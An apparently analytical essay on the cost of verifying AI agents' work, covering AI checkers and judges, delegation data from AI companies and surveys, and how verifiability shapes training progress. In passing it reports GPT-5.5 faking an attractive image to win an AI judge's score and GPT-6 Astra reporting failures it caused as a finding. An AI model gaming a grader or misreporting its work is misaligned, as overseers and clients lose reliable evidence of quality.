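Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 results wrong. A firm's experts have time to check only 300 results, chosen at random, and they catch 80% of the errors in that sample, or about 24. The firm then replaces the experts with an AI checker that covers all 1,000 results but catches only 20% of the errors. Coverage rises from 30% to 100%, but the errors that get through rise from about 76 to 80.

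If the AI checker caught half the errors, only 50 would get through. In this example, the switch reduces errors whenever the AI checker catches more than 24% of them, as eight of the nine combinations of model and effort did in Shen and colleagues' test. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared failures have a large effect but don't estimate its size, so their equation shows how AI checking could mislead a firm but not that it usually does. The firm could also keep having its experts check the 300 results and add the AI checker. Together they would catch more errors than either alone, unless the experts became less careful.

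### How well do AI judges agree with experts?

Many reports and designs can't be checked by running a test, so an AI checker has to judge their quality. For GDPval, OpenAI trained a grader to compare two pieces of work as an expert would. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. A reliable automatic grader would save experts a lot of time, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider this one a full substitute for expert graders.

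Newer results vary by task. Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers label 60 code-review comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority's label on 71.7% of them. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was lower still on the research proposals in *TASTE*. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on research papers and concluded that the models could write useful comments under human oversight but weren't suitable for scoring or screening.

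A grader's accuracy can differ from its rate of agreement with experts. Suppose every GDPval comparison has one right answer, and all graders make mistakes independently. Two people who agree 71% of the time are then each right about 82% of the time, and the AI grader is right about 75% of the time. Even a perfect grader would agree with people only about 82% of the time, so a better grader could in principle have a lower agreement rate.

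People and AI graders will often agree on the wrong verdict if they share a mistake, such as preferring the more polished document even when its figures are wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges, including general language models and models built specifically for making decisions, agreed with one another more than with human labels. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high effort. A firm that gets the same verdict from five AI judges therefore has much less evidence than five independent opinions would provide.

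To measure an AI checker's accuracy, researchers need to compare its verdicts with planted errors, the eventual outcome of the work, or another standard that doesn't rely on opinion.

### What still needs a person?

A checker has to know what the client wanted. For the 32 disputed patches in Shen and colleagues' study, an AI reviewer could show that a patch behaved differently from the official fix, but Django's maintainers would have to decide whether that mattered. An agent can save them time by finding earlier decisions or asking a precise question, but more computing power won't produce an answer if nobody has decided yet.

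Somebody also has to be responsible for the result. Catalini and colleagues describe a "sandwich" in which people decide what they want, agents do the work, and people verify it and accept liability. A person can accept liability without inspecting everything. A restaurant owner is responsible for every meal but tastes only a few, and relies on the kitchen's procedures for the rest.

Anthropic has moved in this direction. In March 2026, it said that its reviewing agents would leave the approval of changes to humans. By October, according to paddo, the team that develops Claude Code was using an AI classifier to assign zero, one or two human approvers to each change. Changes to risky areas such as billing still needed a human approver, and an agent's approval never counted as a person's. Anyone responsible for work checked this way needs good evidence of how reliable the checkers are. In the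 survey that Kerner reports, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

### Does human time still set the limit?

Catalini and colleagues expect the share of work that people can verify to fall towards zero as agents multiply faster than experts. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) agrees that the constraint is now a person's confidence that a code change is right, because people read no faster than before. But Osmani also uses agents to sort incoming changes, which reduces how much a person has to read.

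Suppose people spend 20 minutes checking each result. If AI checkers let them read only 5% of results, the average falls to one minute per result, and the same staff can cover 20 times as much work. If agents produce 100 times the original amount, the staff can keep up only by reading 1%. AI checking would stop human time from limiting output only if the time needed per result kept falling as fast as output grew, without more errors getting through.

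paddo reports that the number of changes accepted by Anthropic's Claude Code team more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share the team later had to reverse fell by over 40%. Effective AI checking could explain this, but so could better code-writing models. If the number of accepted changes exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40%, the total number of reversals would still have risen by 20%. The figures also leave out errors that no one noticed and the hours people spent checking.

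A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. A firm could randomly assign similar pieces of work to AI checking or full human checking, then record the human hours and the errors that got through. AI checking would have lifted the limit if it needed much less human time per result and let through no more errors, even as the volume of work grew several times over. Researchers could plant errors, including the kinds the producing agent tends to make, to measure what each group misses. They would also have to follow the work for years, because security flaws can stay hidden that long. Success with code wouldn't show that AI checking works for legal advice or research, where the trial would need to compare the checkers' verdicts with court rulings or repeated experiments.

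## Does data on what people delegate fit the verification-cost account?

If verification cost determines when delegation is worthwhile, people should tend to delegate tasks that are easy to check. Their choices are imperfect evidence, because people can misjudge what is worth delegating, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. But people who use agents every day have reason to notice which tasks create extra work, and AI companies now publish data on what their customers delegate.

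### What the account predicts

Suppose an accountant has to reconcile a bank account and estimate how many customers won't pay their bills, and each job takes two hours by hand. An agent gets each job right 80% of the time and costs almost nothing to run. The accountant can check the reconciliation in ten minutes but needs 100 minutes to check the estimate. By the break-even formula, delegating the reconciliation saves 86 minutes on average, while delegating the estimate loses four.

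The account therefore predicts that accountants will delegate reconciliations more often than estimates, even though the agent is equally good at both. It also predicts that they will delegate more estimates if they get a faster way to check them.

The model by Huang and colleagues supports the second prediction, with one qualification. They often write the chance of catching an error as 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort put into checking and α is the worker's skill at checking. A new checking tool raises α, so the same effort catches more errors, which makes delegation more attractive as long as errors are worth fixing. But people who were already delegating a task without checking it can't delegate more of it, so a study of them would find no effect.

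Most data can't test either prediction, because easily checked tasks tend to have other features that encourage delegation. Entering invoices is easy to check, but people may instead delegate it because it is dull, it happens on a computer, agents are good at it, or most mistakes do little harm.

| Rival | Why people would delegate | What would count against it as the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
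| AI ability | The agent usually gets the task right | People delegate less when checking is slow, though the agent is equally good |
| Low stakes | A mistake does little harm | A faster check raises delegation while the stakes stay the same |
| Tedium | People dislike the task | People keep dull tasks that are hard to check |
| Digital inputs | The agent can reach everything it needs | People delegate some tasks much more than others that use the same files |
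| Technically minded early users | The people who use agents most happen to do checkable work | The pattern also appears among ordinary workers |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The break-even formula already includes the agent's acceptance rate, and low stakes reduce the standard a check has to meet. A test would need to hold the other features equal and measure whether checking cost still affects what people delegate.

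### What Anthropic's staff hand over

The most direct evidence is people's own explanations of what they delegate. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One nearly stated the verification-cost account, calling Claude "absolutely amazing for everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".

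Other reasons fit the rival explanations better. Staff delegated throwaway research code, where mistakes matter little, and tasks they found boring. On average, they said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. One employee rarely used Claude for tasks under ten minutes, and another found that explaining the background took longer than doing the job. Staff kept design decisions that called for taste or knowledge of the organisation. Those decisions are hard to check, but the models of the time were probably also worse at them than at the work staff delegated.

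Staff also disagreed about whether to use Claude inside or outside their own expertise. Some kept to familiar work so they could follow what Claude was doing, as the account predicts. Others gave it problems involving tools they didn't know well. Unfamiliar work takes longer to do by hand, which makes delegating it more attractive, but it is also harder to check. One engineer relied on Claude's track record instead of checking its work. The engineer compared using Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes and eventually for the daily commute, trusting whatever it suggested.

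More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, although staff used Claude in about 60% of their work on average. In the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the lowest option for the same question about the year ahead is 0–20%. If the question about the present used the same options, someone who could delegate nothing and someone who could delegate a fifth would have given the same answer. Respondents may also have differed on whether "fully" allowed for a light check. They were not anonymous, and keen users were probably more likely to reply.

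Anthropic's figures for 2026 look very different. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing a securities filing, that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision.

The gap between 90% and 26% fits the verification-cost account, since tests can check much of the code but somebody has to judge the direction of research. It fits the ability explanation equally well, because leading research is harder than writing code. The figures also measure different kinds of involvement, since an engineer can make every important decision about a program that Claude writes.

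The change over time is more informative. By the same estimate, which relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. Checking research probably didn't become much easier over the next six months, while the models improved a lot, so the models' greater ability explains the rise better than easier checking does.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half of their working week. In response, employees built tools to monitor the agents' work, which suggests that the time needed to check it was a constraint. But they kept delegating after it became impractical to read everything, when someone who insisted on checking all of it would have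 stopped.

### The same models in different workplaces

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how much of each person's AI output came from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, instead of the ChatGPT chatbot. In organisations outside OpenAI, Codex's share of output, counted in tokens (small units of text), averaged 26.8% for engineers, 15.2% for data analysts and 1.9% for legal staff in June 2026. The verification-cost account predicts this order, but we would also expect it because OpenAI originally built Codex for programmers.

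Inside OpenAI, the gap between lawyers and engineers closed within months. Codex produced almost none of the legal and recruiting staff's AI output in January 2026, about 20% by early April, and 75% within another month. Legal work can't have become that much easier to check in that time. But OpenAI ran training sessions and set no limits on staff usage, so access and encouragement probably explain much of the gap that remains at other companies.

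Those shares measure which tool people used, not which tasks they gave it. Codex users in many occupations relied on it for engineering operations, such as configuring and running software, so OpenAI's lawyers may have delegated technical chores more readily than legal judgment.

People with the same models use them very differently, so Johnston and colleagues suggest that use depends not only on the models' ability but also on access to files, management's expectations, workers' skills and the availability of review processes. Only the last of these is about checking. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, similarly reports that the most valuable uses often involved rearranging jobs and workplaces around AI.

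### What people do with a programming agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. People used 56% of sessions to write, fix or test code, or to direct other agents. Another 17% were for operating software, 14% for planning or exploring, and 13% for data analysis and prose.

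The mix changed quickly, with fixing broken code falling from 33% of sessions to 19% while writing and data analysis doubled from about 10% to 20%. The verification-cost account is compatible with growth in work that tests can't check, but it explains that growth only if checking became easier. Better models or a wider range of users would be a simpler explanation.

The study's results on expertise come closer to testing the account, which predicts that experts will delegate more at a time because they can check work in their field more easily. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with about five from a novice. When Anthropic compared similar work by people in similar occupations, the difference fell to about 9% for each step on a five-point expertise scale, or roughly 41% from novice to expert.

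The expertise rating already includes some checking, because it depends partly on what users asked Claude to verify and on whether they corrected Claude more than it corrected them. It also reflects how precisely they wrote their requests. Experts may delegate more because they can check the result, because they can specify what they want, or both.

Anthropic also counts "verified successes", which require evidence such as passing tests, a saved code change or confirmation from the user. Among sessions that produced code, 34% were verified successes for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else. This weakens the idea that agents are useful only to programmers, although everyone in the sample had chosen to use a programming tool. These rates measure how often evidence of success appeared in a session, not how much effort it took to get that evidence.

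Anthropic couldn't see whether people later kept or discarded the code, so these are not acceptance rates. Acceptance rates for different types of code change would also need careful interpretation. If projects accepted 80% of agents' changes to documentation and 60% of their new features, the reason might be that documentation is easier to check, that it is easier to write, or that mistakes in it matter less.

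### Instructions that people save for their agents

People who write reusable instructions for an agent are more serious about using it than people who try one out of curiosity. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, analysed 887,568 such instruction files from the code-sharing site GitHub. They measured how closely each file's description matched nearly 18,000 task statements in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and averaged the results for each of 748 occupations.

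Programmers ranked first and software testers second, which fits the verification-cost account. Management analysts, who advise organisations on how to run themselves, ranked third, although their advice is among the hardest work to check. Surgeons and roofers ranked near the bottom because their jobs require manual work, which an agent can't do.

The rankings correlated at 0.47 with a measure of whether AI software could halve the time a task takes, and at 0.26 with actual use of Claude. They correlated more strongly, at 0.56, with an index of how easily developers could train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

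That index comes from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026). Verification is one of its eight components, which also include how easily developers can simulate the task and whether software can access the necessary tools, so we can't tell from a correlation with the whole index whether verification is responsible. The verification score also covers checks used in training rather than the checks people do on delegated work.

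The index is still useful because researchers can use it to separate suitability for this kind of training from general exposure to AI. Across all tasks, it correlates at 0.91 with a standard measure of exposure to language models. Without physical tasks, which score low on both, the correlation falls to 0.38. The two measures then differ mostly on knowledge and creative work, where AI saves time but the result is hard to verify or the setting is hard to simulate.

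Lee and colleagues also found that occupations requiring a master's degree had fewer matching files than the availability of AI tools would predict, and the shortfall grew with pay. Tool availability therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern. Highly trained people may do work that is harder to check or to describe in advance. They may also prefer not to automate their own jobs. It isn't possible to tell from the files which of these reasons apply.

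The data may also reflect the influence of early users. People who publish agent instructions on GitHub are unusually technical, although Lee and colleagues got similar results from about 53,000 instructions in a separate marketplace. An instruction file shows only that somebody set up an agent for a task, not whether they used it or how they checked the results.

### Scores that don't measure the cost of checking

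A worker can produce something or judge what somebody else has produced. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, used an AI model to score all 19,265 tasks in one version of O*NET on this distinction. On a random sample of 200 tasks, the model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human raters' scores. The raters' scores correlated with one another at only 0.52 on average.

Gan separately scored whether current AI could do each task. Among white-collar occupations, the two scores correlate at −0.35, so occupations with more production work tend to have somewhat fewer tasks that AI can do. A study could therefore estimate the effects of AI's ability and the type of work separately.

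However, tasks of the same type can differ in verification cost. Writing code that already has tests and writing a legal memo both count as production, but the code takes far less time to check. Gan's theoretical model includes the share of checking that a machine can do, which would capture this difference, but the task scores don't measure that share.

Gan's employment results also don't show delegation to agents. White-collar occupations with more production work have grown more slowly in every period since 2012. The gap began long before anyone could give the work to an AI agent, and it did not clearly change after 2022.

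Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, had AI models rate how much of each O*NET task a person could hand to an agent in October 2026. When the ratings are weighted by employment in 146 countries, tasks that people could delegate at least in part take up 35.2% of working time, while tasks they could delegate fully take up only 2.5%. Some of that gap is due to checking, because a task counts as partly delegable if somebody has to review the result. But the paper doesn't score verification cost separately, since the barriers it records are physical work, accountability, trust and access. The ratings correlate at 0.93 with exposure to AI and 0.69 with observed use, which suggests that they mostly reflect what AI is able to do.

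Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, has a similar limitation. Its January report (Anthropic, 2026) introduced measures of skill, complexity, autonomy, success and purpose, and its June report (Anthropic, 2026) added a label for what each conversation produced. If the label shows that Claude produced a spreadsheet, we still can't tell how much effort it took to check.

Surveys about ability also leave out checking, since people can believe an agent is able to do a task and still not trust it enough to skip the check. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports a survey of about 9,700 people. About 33% said AI could do 30–60% of their tasks, 14% said 60–90%, and around 4% said all of them. Roughly half therefore put the share at 30% or more, which is a weaker claim than the headline makes.

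### Ordinary workers and the cases that don't fit

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey on ten common tasks. The 1,106 employed adults surveyed came from a panel that represents the US population, so the results don't rely on early users. The table shows four of the tasks and what checking each usually involves.

| Task | Typical check | Workers doing the task who use AI |
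|---|---|---|
| Designing computer systems or software | Running tests, reading code | 57% |
| Analysing data | Rerunning calculations, judging the method | 46% |
| Reading work documents | Reading the documents | 39% |
| Maintaining records | Comparing entries with a source | 25% |

Software ranks first, so its lead isn't only a result of studying programmers. But record-keeping, which is often the easiest of the four to check, ranks last of the ten tasks. Ordinary software may already do much of it, or the records may be in systems that AI tools can't access.

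Record-keeping ranks higher on a measure closer to delegation. Epoch AI asked workers whether AI now does all or nearly all of a task that they used to give to a colleague or contractor. The three highest shares, among all respondents, were 7.1% for data analysis, 5.7% for reading documents and 5.3% for maintaining records. These shares also depend on how many people have each task in their job.

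Delegating the reading of documents is a clearer problem for the account. As with Bradshaw's summary of customer feedback, checking the AI's summary in full takes away most of the saving. People probably accept the summary as it is, or use it to decide which documents to read properly. The Reddit users who acted on AI legal advice because it sounded like a lawyer's are a similar case, with more at stake.

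Epoch AI's figures on editing don't show how carefully people checked AI results. Workers used 66% of results with minor edits at most, including 6% unchanged, and substantially reworked or redid 5%. Someone might change a document's greeting without checking its figures, or check everything and change nothing. The amount of editing also had no consistent relationship with whether people reported saving time.

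Writing tasks vary in how hard they are to check. A manager who asks for an email declining a meeting can check it in 20 seconds, knowing what it was supposed to say, but a report on a competitor's finances takes much longer. Researchers therefore need to measure how hard each task is to check before they look at what people delegate. Otherwise, they may make the data fit the account by assuming that whatever people delegate must have been easy to check.

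People often use AI summaries and advice without checking them, which is evidence against the idea that they delegate only when checking is easy. It doesn't refute the weak form of that idea, that among otherwise similar tasks, people are more likely to delegate the ones that are easier to check. It also doesn't show that people who skip the check end up better off.

The evidence that tedium leads people to delegate is also mixed. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers how much they wanted AI to take over tasks in their jobs. When workers were at least moderately in favour, they cited freeing up time for more valuable work in 69% of cases and repetitiveness in 47%. But the ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in an earlier study. Some of those occupations may be small, and the data come from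 early 2025, but wanting to get rid of a task doesn't seem to be enough to make people use AI for it.

### A study that would settle the matter

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have already published task-level data, and Lee and colleagues have measured how closely agent instructions match individual tasks. Researchers could start by testing whether the verification score, separated from the other seven scores, predicts matching instructions among tasks in the same occupation that AI can do equally well. Comparing legal tasks only with each other would remove the difference between lawyers and programmers. The tasks would still differ in stakes and tedium, though, and the verification score would still come from an AI model reading a one-sentence description.

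A randomised trial would be more convincing. Before it began, experts who weren't taking part would do each type of task by hand and record how long it took. They would then review the agent's attempts, some with planted errors, and record how long it took to catch 90% of the errors. This would give each type of task a production cost, an acceptance rate and a verification cost before anyone saw what people delegated. The researchers would then choose pairs of tasks from the same occupation that differ in verification cost but match on production cost, acceptance rate, stakes, tedium and access to files. If people more often delegated the task with the lower verification cost in each pair, none of the rival explanations would account for it.

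To test whether adding a check raises delegation, the researchers would randomly assign people to four groups.

| | Ordinary checking | Faster checking |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent | Group A | Group B |
| Better agent | Group C | Group D |

The faster check might use a tool that links every figure in a report to its source. The agent must not have access to the links or the results of the check, because it could use them to correct its mistakes, and people might then delegate more because the work had improved. Groups A and C would need a similar-looking tool that saves no time, in case people take any new tool as a sign that their employer wants them to delegate.

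If group B delegates more than group A, easier checking raises delegation even when ability, stakes, tedium and access stay the same. If group C delegates more than A but B doesn't, ability matters and the account's most distinctive prediction has failed. The trial should leave out tasks that people already delegate unchecked, since the model by Huang and colleagues predicts no change for those tasks.

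The trial wouldn't have to be very large. If group A delegates 30% of its tasks and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, they would need about 356 tasks per group, assuming every choice is independent. But one person's choices tend to be similar, because some people delegate nearly everything and others almost nothing. With 20 tasks per person and a correlation of 0.2 among each person's choices, each group would need about 1,700 tasks, or 86 people.

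The researchers would also have to record total working time and the errors people missed. A checking tool could lead people to delegate more while making the work worse if it made them more confident in wrong answers, as the new display tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did.

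## Do easily checked fields advance fastest in both AI ability and delegation?

A trial can vary how hard the work is to check while holding the agent's ability constant. Outside trials, agents may be best at the work that is easiest to check, because AI developers can train a model far more easily on tasks that a computer can score.

The simplest version of this claim is Wei's verifier's law, which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Neither quantity has a unit, so the law is better read as a ranking, in which AI improves faster on whichever of two tasks is easier to verify. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also makes the bolder prediction that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

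The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reaches a similar view in *Verifiability*. In the 1980s, he writes, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could write the job down as rules, as with bookkeeping. Karpathy thinks the best predictor now is whether a computer can verify the result, because a model can then practise. Practice requires that the model can start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. A lawsuit meets none of these conditions, since nobody can rerun the same trial, each one takes months or years, and no program scores the argument. On such tasks, models have to imitate people or rely on skills that carry over from other training.

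### How a check becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the results that pass an automatic check. One common version works like this:

1. The developer collects problems with known answers, such as a maths problem whose answer is 72.
2. The model makes several attempts at the problem, say eight.
3. A program gives one point to each attempt that ends in 72 and none to the others. Suppose two attempts get it right.
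4. The program subtracts the average score, here 0.25, from each attempt's score. The two right attempts end up with +0.75 and the six wrong ones with −0.25.
5. The training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that text like the right attempts becomes more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely.
6. The process repeats with other problems.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. An exact check is therefore useless for training until the model can sometimes pass it.

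The time and money spent on each check matter because training requires so many checks. If training uses 100,000 problems with eight attempts at each, a program that takes one second per check can score all 800,000 attempts in about nine days on one machine, or about 15 minutes on a thousand. If an expert spent GDPval's average of 109 minutes on each attempt, scoring would take over 700 years of full-time work and cost about $69 million. A large AI company could afford that, but the field would have to be valuable enough to justify the expense.

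### Two routes from cheap checks to delegation

Quick checks can help developers train a better agent, which raises its acceptance rate, and can help users review its results faster. The break-even formula shows how both affect the saving. If the agent's running time is negligible, the share of production time saved per attempt equals the acceptance rate minus checking time as a share of production time. The figures below are invented.

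| Work | Acceptance rate | Checking, as a share of production time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| Legal memos | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Legal memos with faster checks | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Legal memos with a better agent | 90% | 50% | 40% |

Delegating code saves 70 percentage points more than delegating memos. Of those points, 40 come from memos being slower to check and 30 from the agent being worse at writing them. But someone who knows only that people delegate more code than memos can't work out that split. And if the agent is worse at memos because developers couldn't score them in training, the difficulty of checking ultimately causes the whole gap.

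The same pattern could arise without either route. Models can learn from the huge amount of code on the internet, software is worth a lot of money, and the people who build AI write code themselves. According to a MarketNews summary of a later talk, Karpathy now thinks ability depends on both how verifiable a task is and how much AI companies emphasise it in training.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, on Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but got 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both fields are easy to check, so verifiability alone can't explain why a model leads in one and trails in the other.

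Easily checked tasks also tend to have other features that help with training. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that a single underlying factor accounted for 69% of the variation in their eight scores, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of verification.

Delegation can also raise AI ability. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a model by Farboodi and colleagues in which doing a task generates data, the data improves the algorithm, and the better algorithm does more of the task. Verifiable tasks generate the most useful data. AI ability could therefore grow faster in a field that people started delegating early, for whatever reason.

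### Progress in fields that a computer can score

Formal mathematics fits the law very well, because a computer can check any number of attempted proofs. Claude's first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model formalized the proof in 30 hours, about nine times faster. Some of the speedup may come from running more agents at once.

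Games have exact scores too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

METR compares fields by time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% of the time. It measures task length by how long the task takes a person. The table shows the results from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

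| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Slow progress in self-driving fits Karpathy's conditions, since a car on a real road can't repeat the same near miss a thousand times. Computer use fits less well, because programs can score it, yet models were about two years behind their level in mathematics and software. On one test, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures, and a better check wouldn't have fixed those. Models have since improved a lot, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 89.3% for that model on part of a newer version of the test. An easy check may therefore be a better guide to whether AI will master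 a task than to how soon it will.

This comparison can't test the law properly, because nearly all the fields in it have tasks that are easy to score. METR also warns that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect rapid progress. Wei's evidence has a similar weakness. He observes that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify, but also that a benchmark without a quick check would be unlikely to become popular. We would therefore mostly see AI solving easily checked benchmarks even if it were improving just as fast at tasks that are hard to check.

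The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. With intervals this wide, only large differences between fields mean much.

### Progress where people are the judges

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and an agent's score is the share of its results they judge to be at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and by November 2026 Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

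Whether progress on freelance work is slower than progress in coding depends on how we measure it. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose by 57 percentage points in eight months, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work, rose by 39 points in 13 months. But the freelance score grew more than 16-fold, compared with about 3.4-fold for the coding score, which started much higher.

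A fairer comparison is how much one upgrade improved the same model on different tests. The scores below come from Anthropic's launch table, and the last column shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the upgrade closed.

| Test | What decides the score | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Distance to 100% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | Simulation | 27.6% | 64.9% | 52% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | Program | 83.5% | 89.3% | 35% |
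| Remote Labor Index | People | 17.9% | 41.3% | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer key | 65.6% | 74.2% | 25% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Tests and a maintainer's standards | 32.4% | 49.1% | 25% |
| AA-Briefcase (office work) | Written criteria | 61.5% | 66.1% | 12% |

Simulated robotics improved most and office work least, as the law predicts. But the freelance projects improved slightly more than the exam with an answer key. Six tests of different difficulty can't establish a ranking, though they don't suggest that progress stops on tasks that can't be checked exactly.

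A better setup may explain part of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores. The Center for AI Safety gave later agents up to 24 hours per project, access to over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that agents can do a whole job.

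Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of AI output from experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task, for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. Output counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks, a pattern Mertens and colleagues call a "rising tide".

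That finding is about the length of tasks, not how easy they are to check. The averages for different types of job are only weak evidence about checking. Legal work had the lowest success rate, 49.8%, which fits the claim that AI advances fastest where work is easy to check. But the highest rate, 69.0%, was for the written side of installation, maintenance and repair rather than for computing. These averages also measure how often AI succeeds, not how fast it is improving. And the ratings may overstate AI's success on work that is hard to check, because an error that the rater misses counts as a success.

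Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own staff's work fit the law better. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65% of the criteria for human employees, and did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models still fell short of the standard for employees.

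### Training with rubrics and AI judges

Developers can also train models on work that has no exact check. An expert writes a rubric listing what a good result should contain, and an AI judge awards points for each item. For a memo on cancelling a contract, the rubric might give four points for finding the notice clause, three for applying the current law and three for stating the deadline. A memo that misses only the deadline gets seven out of ten, and that score replaces the pass or fail in step 3. Once the rubric is written, the judge can apply it to thousands of attempts.

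A rubric makes more of a field checkable, so verifiability depends partly on how much someone is willing to spend. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink allow for rubrics and AI judges in their verification score, but verification was still one of the two lowest-scoring of their eight features.

AI judges can also be badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and training a model with a judge that doesn't open the file would reward faking.

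But the same judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. Step 4 uses only the differences between attempts' scores, so adding two points to every score would not affect training. A judge that scores too generously to decide whether a client should accept the work might therefore still be good enough for training, at least until the model learns to exploit the judge's errors. The judge would also have to rank attempts at the same project correctly, which is harder than ranking whole models.

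### Checks for training and checks for users

Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that developers often check results with information that users don't have. With a competition maths problem, for example, only the developer has the answer key, and without it, checking a solution can be almost as hard as finding one. Training can therefore make an agent better at a task without making its results easier for users to check.

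| | User can check cheaply | User can't check cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can score cheaply | Code with a test suite, formal proofs | Maths without an answer key, translation into a language the user can't read |
| Developer can't score cheaply | An email in the user's own voice, a song for a wedding | Business strategy, a ten-year investment plan |

The verifier's law concerns the rows of this table, and the claim about delegation concerns the columns. Developers can compare a model's translation with existing human translations, but a user who can't read Japanese has nothing to compare it with. The couple can tell within a minute whether they like the wedding song, but a developer can't write a program to test whether it suits their taste. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found musicians to be among the occupations that are highly exposed to language models but hard to train for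 in this way.

Sometimes users can check the answer to their own problem exactly. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones. Google's AlphaEvolve system proposes arrangements, measures them and builds on the best. The user wants only this answer and can measure it, so AlphaEvolve doesn't need to do well on other problems.

Kim suggests that agents can also create their own checks while they work. An agent can write tests or split a problem into parts that are easier to verify. These checks are weaker than the ones used in training because the agent may have misread the request.

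### When ability and delegation part ways

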